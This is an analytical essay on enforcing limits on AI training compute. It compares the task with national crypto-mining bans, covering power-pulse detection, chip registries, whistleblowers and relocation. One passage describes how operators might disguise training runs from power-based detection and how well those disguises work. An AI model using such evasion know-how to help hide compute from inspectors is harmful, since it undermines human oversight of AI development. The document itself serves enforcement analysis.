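If running a model is legal and training one is not, an inspector who has found a site needs to know which it is doing, and monthly electricity use is not enough to tell. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) explains that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust the model. But an electricity meter does not record how much text the chips have processed, so a site that uses 19,000 kWh a month could be training a model on some amount of text or running one on about three times as much.

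How power use varies over time is more informative. In conventional training, all the chips calculate at the same time, then exchange their results before starting the next step. They draw less power during the exchange, so the site's load rises and falls in a regular pulse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites swings of tens of megawatts at a large data centre while Meta was training its largest Llama 3.1 model. Inference doesn't produce this regular pulse, because requests arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing.

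In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham developed a way to find this pulse with a meter outside the operator's control. The pulse is hard to find because its speed varies, for instance when one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. Their program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece. It then uses a technique borrowed from sonar to look for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

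In simulations of a data centre, the program detected at least 96% of training runs while raising a false alarm in 1% of five-minute periods with no training run. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the pulse was perfectly steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, but utilities usually store one every 15 minutes or every hour, so inspectors would need to install their own meters.

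A false-alarm rate of 1% means about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results of many periods, which reduces false alarms to about one per 1,000 days of monitoring.

They then tested eight ways an operator might try to disguise training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work done in each step had much effect. The most successful version hid the pulse in 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still exposed 87% of the runs. In experiments with a very small language model, this disguise also required 93% more computing to get an equally good result. It is uncertain whether the increase would be as large for a large model.

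The results apply to a declared data centre where training would be the main load, so they do not show that a utility could find a hidden site this way. The simulated pulse also repeats about once a second. In the power records Parshall used from three real training jobs, pulses came only once every 10 to 16 seconds, slower than anything in the range Kimpson and colleagues searched. They say the range could be extended, but this would require longer pieces of the recording.

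The pulse is also weaker at small sites. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single AI chip during training and found that its power varied by only a few watts out of about 370, because it had no other chips to wait for. In one of Parshall's records, the combined power of 16 H100s rose and fell by about 2.4 kW, or 9% of the site's total load.

Parshall added that record to real measurements from a university campus to test whether a meter shared with other customers could detect the AI load. Large buildings receive power over three live wires. When the AI load was on only one of them, a detector found the pulse in every hour of the test, both at a single building and at a part of the campus network drawing about 1 MW. When the load was spread evenly over all three, the detector mostly could not distinguish the pulse from the power use of other equipment.

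Neither method would help find hidden inference, because inference doesn't produce a pulse. A pulse also doesn't prove that someone is training a model, because other machines can produce one. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some permitted AI work, such as running a model on a large batch of test questions, may produce a similar repeating pattern.

### Meters, private power and newer chips

Parshall's estimates assume that the enforcer can trust the electricity data. That is reasonable when a government is looking for private operators on its own territory. But under a treaty between rival states, the government supplying the data may be the one hiding the chips. Neither China nor the United States could rely on the other's utility records to rule out secret sites without some independent check on the meters.

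The method is also limited to grid power. Parshall leaves private generation, such as the small dams that supplied some Chinese miners, for later work.

All the building counts are for the United States. About 85% of commercial meters there are smart meters, which can provide the hourly readings that the load-factor test needs. A country with a smaller share of smart meters would have to install more before it could use the test. Other countries would also have different numbers of premises that could hide a site, so the number of visits would differ too.

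False alarms are a bigger problem for a national search than for a single building. The simple test for a 20% rise flagged 17 of the 804 meters before Parshall had added any AI load. The United States has about 1.22 million business accounts that average at least as much power as a 16-chip site. At the same rate, the test would wrongly flag about 26,000 of them, nearly as many as the number of workplaces OSHA inspects in a year.

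Searching for the training pulse would be worse, because if each of the country's 200,000 feeders produced one false alarm a day, utilities would have about six million to deal with every month. Parshall says AI produced the appendices containing these tests, so other researchers should repeat the tests before a utility relies on the results. The inspection counts are easier to check, since anyone can put the numbers into the formula.

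Newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips provide about 18 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the treaty's limit, and would draw about 18 kW with cooling. The most efficient design that Parshall considers would cut a 16-chip site's draw to about 15 kW, though it needs specialised liquid cooling. That is still as much as 12 homes use, but at a lower draw, more businesses use enough power that they could hide a site.

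Better training methods could reduce the load much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, which is why their treaty would also restrict AI research. If that trend continued, work that now takes 16 H100s and 26 kW would take about 9 kW after one year and less than 3 kW after two, which is less than one mining rig uses.

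## Where mining and AI computing differ as enforcement problems

A small AI site may one day draw no more power than a mining rig, but each kilowatt-hour will probably still be worth far more to the site's owner than to a miner. Price penalties that can stop a miner are therefore weak against AI. A few of the other differences help the enforcer.

### What a kilowatt-hour earns

On 6 December 2026, miners earned $19.04 a day for each petahash per second (1,000 TH/s), according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). At that rate, an S21 XP mining machine earns $5.14 a day from 87.5 kWh, or 5.9 cents per kWh. That is about $156 a month, half of what it earned when a bitcoin cost $77,700.

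An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The chip draws about 1.6 kW, including its share of the server and cooling, so it earns about $1.84 per kWh, 31 times as much as the mining rig. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, or more than $4 per kWh. Rental prices vary with how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74 for completed H100 rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Even the lower price works out to $1.71 per kWh.

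The table compares China's 2021 surcharges, at the exchange rate of the time, with what each machine now earns.

| Surcharge per kWh | Share of S21 XP revenue | Share of H100 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| National minimum, just under 5 cents | about 80% | about 3% |
| Sichuan, about 31 cents | about 530% | about 17% |

Sichuan's surcharge would stop any miner who paid it. An H100 owner who paid both the surcharge and the American household price for electricity would still have about $1.37 left per kWh. The surcharge would have to reach about $1.68 per kWh, more than five times Sichuan's, to make that owner switch off chips already bought. Even that might not stop a developer of a banned model, who might pay well above the market price for computing because they cannot lawfully rent chips for that work.

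The same gap affects the incentive to steal electricity. At the American household price, electricity would cost nearly three times what an S21 XP earns, but only about 9% of an H100's rental income. An AI operator therefore has little reason to risk discovery by bypassing the meter. This makes AI harder to police, because an energy balance cannot detect operators who pay for their electricity.

A falling bitcoin price also helps enforcers by making mining less profitable. Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025) puts average revenue per petahash at $39.82 a day in November 2025, and EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) puts it at about $33 a year later. After the further fall in December, an older rig, the S19K Pro, loses its owner about a dollar a day even with power at 5 cents per kWh. Governments cannot count on a similar slump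 in AI, where the H100's rental price was rising in late November.

Confiscation works better than a surcharge because AI chips are expensive. A hidden site with 16 H100s worth $500,000 would earn about $34,000 a month at the rental price if it ran around the clock. Electricity at the household price would cost $3,100 a month and wear, spread over four years, would cost $10,400, leaving about $21,000. Police would have to seize about 40% of such sites each year for confiscation alone to cancel the profit, or 12% if owners also paid Iran's maximum fine of three times the equipment's value. For a mining rig on Iranian power that earned $321 a month, the equivalent figures were nearly 50% and about 14%. The threat of seizure is therefore about as strong against AI as against mining, if the enforcer can find the sites.

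### How much failure a limit can tolerate

Iran and Kosovo restricted mining to save electricity, so every rig they shut down helped, and a ban that removes 80% of the load delivers roughly 80% of the benefit. But a ban on a dangerous AI model might achieve almost nothing at 80% compliance if just one of the remaining groups could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose ten unconnected groups are each running a copy of such a model, and the enforcer has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. On average it will stop eight, but its chance of stopping all ten is only 11%. To have a 95% chance of stopping them all, it would need a 99.5% chance of finding each one, which no search for miners or cannabis growers has come near.

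A finished AI model is a file that can be copied. When police seize a mining rig, they stop all its future mining, but seizing a server does not eliminate a model that its owner has already sent to someone else.

Limits on training leave more room for imperfect enforcement until the run is complete. An operator who loses 80% of the chips needs five times as long, so a two-year run would take ten years. But better methods may shorten that delay. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, they would make up for a fivefold loss of chips in about 18 months.

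Partial enforcement would serve the aims of many AI limits. A model that helps criminals write fraudulent messages does harm roughly in proportion to how many it writes, so closing most of the sites running it would prevent most of the harm. Enforcing that kind of limit would be much like enforcing a mining ban. Kryś and colleagues point out that anyone can download an openly released model, but running it at scale takes specialised chips that most people cannot afford. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the leading ones and defences improve.

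### What outsiders can count

Bitcoin's worldwide hash rate had a 30-day average of nearly 1,100 EH/s in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026). Miners cannot earn bitcoins without adding to this public total, so researchers could tell that many Chinese machines had really stopped in 2021.

AI computing has no such total, because a chip's calculations leave no public record and a machine running a finished model need not connect to the internet. The closest substitute is a count of chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper predicts that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each of those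 were equivalent to an H100, they would fill more than 60,000 sites at the draft treaty's limit of 16 per site. A register that missed one chip in a thousand would still leave out about 20,000.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is or what it is doing. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, which drew on permits, company documents and satellite images, covered buildings that hold only 15% of the chips. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), electricity data do not show what a chip is doing either, because climate simulation and financial modelling can use power in much the same way as AI training. Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity as well as electricity data has identified training with 95% accuracy, but only where the data centre cooperated. Ansari found no systematic test of that software against operators who were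 trying to disguise their work.

Mining is also easier to check afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check each other's compliance, notes that an inspector can confirm mining results quickly and with near certainty, without repeating the work. If an AI company claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, the claim might arouse suspicion but would be harder to disprove.

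AI computing is harder for enforcers to see than mining. Its closest equivalent to mining pools is cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. Their billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready for use. It does not cover chips that owners keep on their own premises. A customer can also divide a job among several companies, which Kryś and colleagues expect to be difficult to detect unless the companies share information.

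### Reusable chips and chip registries

In one respect, Ethereum's change of rules in September 2022 was more effective than any government's mining ban. Once the software stopped rewarding proof-of-work, nobody anywhere could earn ether, its currency, by mining, and no one had to inspect any buildings. No one can cancel the reward for using AI in the same way, because the reward is the output of the computation.

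George and colleagues compared hourly electricity use in the United States just before and just after the switch. They estimate that it fell by 6.8 to 16.6 GW, or 1.3–3.2%, and by more in regions with many Ethereum nodes, the computers that maintain the currency's ledger. These figures look too high, given that all the world's Bitcoin miners together drew about 16 GW in mid-2024. Some of the fall probably had another cause, such as the weather.

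The evidence that miners moved their GPUs to other currencies, such as Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin, is stronger because it comes from hash rates. But the estimate that this move cancelled about 30% of the saving is only rough, given the doubts about the electricity figures.

The effect of redeploying chips depends on the purpose of the limit. A government trying to save energy gains nothing when a GPU switches from mining one currency to another, but a government worried about a dangerous model does gain when a chip moves from banned training to permitted work. However, the versatility of AI chips makes a limit harder to enforce, because the owner can return the chip to training later, and possessing it does not prove an offence the way possessing a Bitcoin ASIC does under a mining ban.

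Enforcement is easier for AI chips because only a few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips, three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An authority could therefore track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building and, as a last resort, halt production. A supplier can already cut off whole countries. In November 2026, Nvidia told its partners to hold server shipments to four countries in South-East Asia, EconoTimes reported. Iran had no such control over the supply of mining rigs, and smugglers replaced the ones that police seized. With a working registry, an operator who lost AI chips in a raid would have trouble replacing them.

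Registration is weakest for chips already sold, and it may also miss consumer GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. The table lists some of the main tools, the number of proposals that include each, and the nearest equivalent in the mining bans.

| Tool | Proposals that include it | Nearest equivalent against miners |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at monitored sites | 7 of 8 | Oversight of Iran's licensed farms |
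| Register of chip locations | 7 of 8 | Iran's licence applications, which few miners made |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 of 8 | Seldom needed, since power suppliers knew the large farms |
| Inspections of suspected sites on demand | 6 of 8 | Raids |
| Monitoring of power use | 5 of 8 | The same method |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 of 8 | Paid tip-offs |
| Detection of illegal chip trading | 2 of 8 | Action against rig smugglers |

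Manufacturers could also build limits into the chips. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-level tools and found that those most useful for a treaty, such as on-chip meters that count calculations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread enough. A registry relies on chip-making being concentrated, and it may become less so during those five and a half to eight years.

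### Who has a reason to report

Neighbours complained about miners whose rigs contributed to blackouts, and power companies that were losing money searched for them. Neither has a reason to act against an AI site that pays its electricity bills and stays within the capacity of its connection, so enforcers looking for AI would lack many of the leads that exposed miners.

Insiders could provide some leads instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programmes could remain effective if developers spread AI over small clusters, because a very scattered network would probably need many accomplices. For example, if 100 people know about a secret project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. With ten people it is 18%, and an operator working alone has no accomplices who could report the project.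 Whistleblowers, like random inspections, are therefore much better at exposing a large training run than one person running a finished model.

Enforcers could also afford to pay informants large rewards. A reward of a tenth of the hardware's value would be $50,000 for a site with 16 H100s, more than 20 times the largest reward Iran has offered for reporting a mine. The enforcer could fund it by selling a few of the seized chips to a registered buyer.

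However, people can only report what they recognise. In Zhejiang, investigators confirmed mining at a number of state bodies, almost half of which had infected computers and had not known about the mining. Someone who was paid to keep a few servers in a back room might likewise believe the work was lawful.

A network open to volunteers has to let strangers join, so an investigator can join too. If the members exchange data directly, the investigator will see some of their internet addresses, as a mining pool's operator does, although careful members would use proxies.

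### Relocation and agreement between states

George and colleagues estimate that American mining growth offset 31–37% of the effect of China's ban. That growth required rigs, buildings and power connections in a new country. AI work can move more easily because a customer can send it over a network to chips already running abroad.

Relocation makes a ban on a dangerous AI model much harder to enforce than a mining ban. Iran and Kosovo needed no foreign help to free up electricity, since a rig that left the country no longer used local power. A ban on a dangerous model gains much less from driving developers abroad, because they can finish training there and the model can come back as a file. A country acting alone might lose the whole benefit of its ban, while China lost perhaps a third of the benefit of its mining ban.

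Bitcoin has a fixed supply of new coins, so when Chinese mining farms closed, their income passed to miners elsewhere. AI has no equivalent mechanism. But chips would become cheaper abroad if demand fell in one large country, and a rival government might see the pause as a chance to get ahead.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide system that combines limits built into chips, a registry of chips and their users, and legal controls on production and export. They compare it to income tax, which employers withhold before paying wages and auditors later check for evasion. A licence would similarly block a forbidden training run in advance. They acknowledge that governments may not yet have the will to set this up.

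The system would also require rivals to trust or check each other's enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would do either. The mining bans offer little guidance, because none of the three governments had to prove to a rival that its ban was working. When Chinese mining appeared to fall to zero in July 2021, outsiders relying on pool data could not tell that some had continued.

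Because chip production is concentrated, fewer governments have to agree at first. The few that host the essential suppliers could block chip sales to countries outside the agreement. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful even if training becomes decentralised, because developers would still need as many chips.

### Three readings of the mining bans

Supporters of decentralised AI can point to how quickly Bitcoin recovered from China's ban. China had the most miners and closed its large farms within weeks, yet the network regained almost all of its hash rate by the end of the year, and China still has about 12% of the world's mining. Kryś and colleagues describe AI projects that aim for the same resilience. Anyone could contribute chips without a central authority's approval, other members would check the work cryptographically, and the network would keep running if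 some machines disappeared. Startups in the field had raised about $145 million by 2025. Volunteers have already pooled home computers on a large scale for scientific research through Folding@home, which had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak.

On this view, a ban would punish people who obey it and leave the network to those who don't. Supporters also think collectively owned models could benefit the public by preventing a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but they agree that there would be no obvious way to shut down a network with no central operator.

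Bitcoin recovered largely because miners could work legally in the United States and elsewhere, so its recovery does not show that it would survive a ban in every major country. Bitcoin also pays each miner automatically for work that a single rig can do alone. As of 2025, no AI training network was fully decentralised. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any improvement volunteers make.

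Researchers who favour limits conclude instead that the mining states lacked the best tools. Iran and Kosovo relied on electricity data, tip-offs and raids, and had no reliable record of who owned the machines. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman models distributed training below the proposed thresholds and finds it feasible at extra cost, but concludes that chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make it possible to monitor such training again. An operator who needs more chips to make up for lost efficiency also has more purchases to hide.

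Koopmanschap and Barten share some of that confidence. They expect governments to be able to track new chips and control known data centres even if the legal threshold falls. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to conceal them. In one test, software searching satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 going undetected if its owner were actively hiding it.

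The case for registries is therefore strong for large projects that need new chips. It is much weaker for small projects that use chips sold before registration began, and if the threshold were low enough to cover those projects, enforcers would have to rely more on searching for hidden sites.

George and colleagues worry about displacement, which can undo a policy even when enforcement is good. China closed its large farms, but the policy lost part of its effect because mining grew abroad. Better detection inside China would not have prevented the growth in Texas. Everyone complied with Ethereum's switch because the software required it, but the switch also lost part of its effect because owners found new uses for their machines. George and colleagues expect AI to pose similar problems.

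Their concern is energy use and emissions, and a policy that loses a third of its effect on those is still worth having. They see displacement as able to undermine climate policy because there are no comprehensive rules, such as a worldwide carbon price. The closest equivalent for AI would be a chip registry, which could track machines that change owner or country. It would not stop a customer from sending work to registered chips in a country that permits the work. Displacement is therefore a serious objection to a limit that one country imposes alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement covering most of the countries where the chips are.
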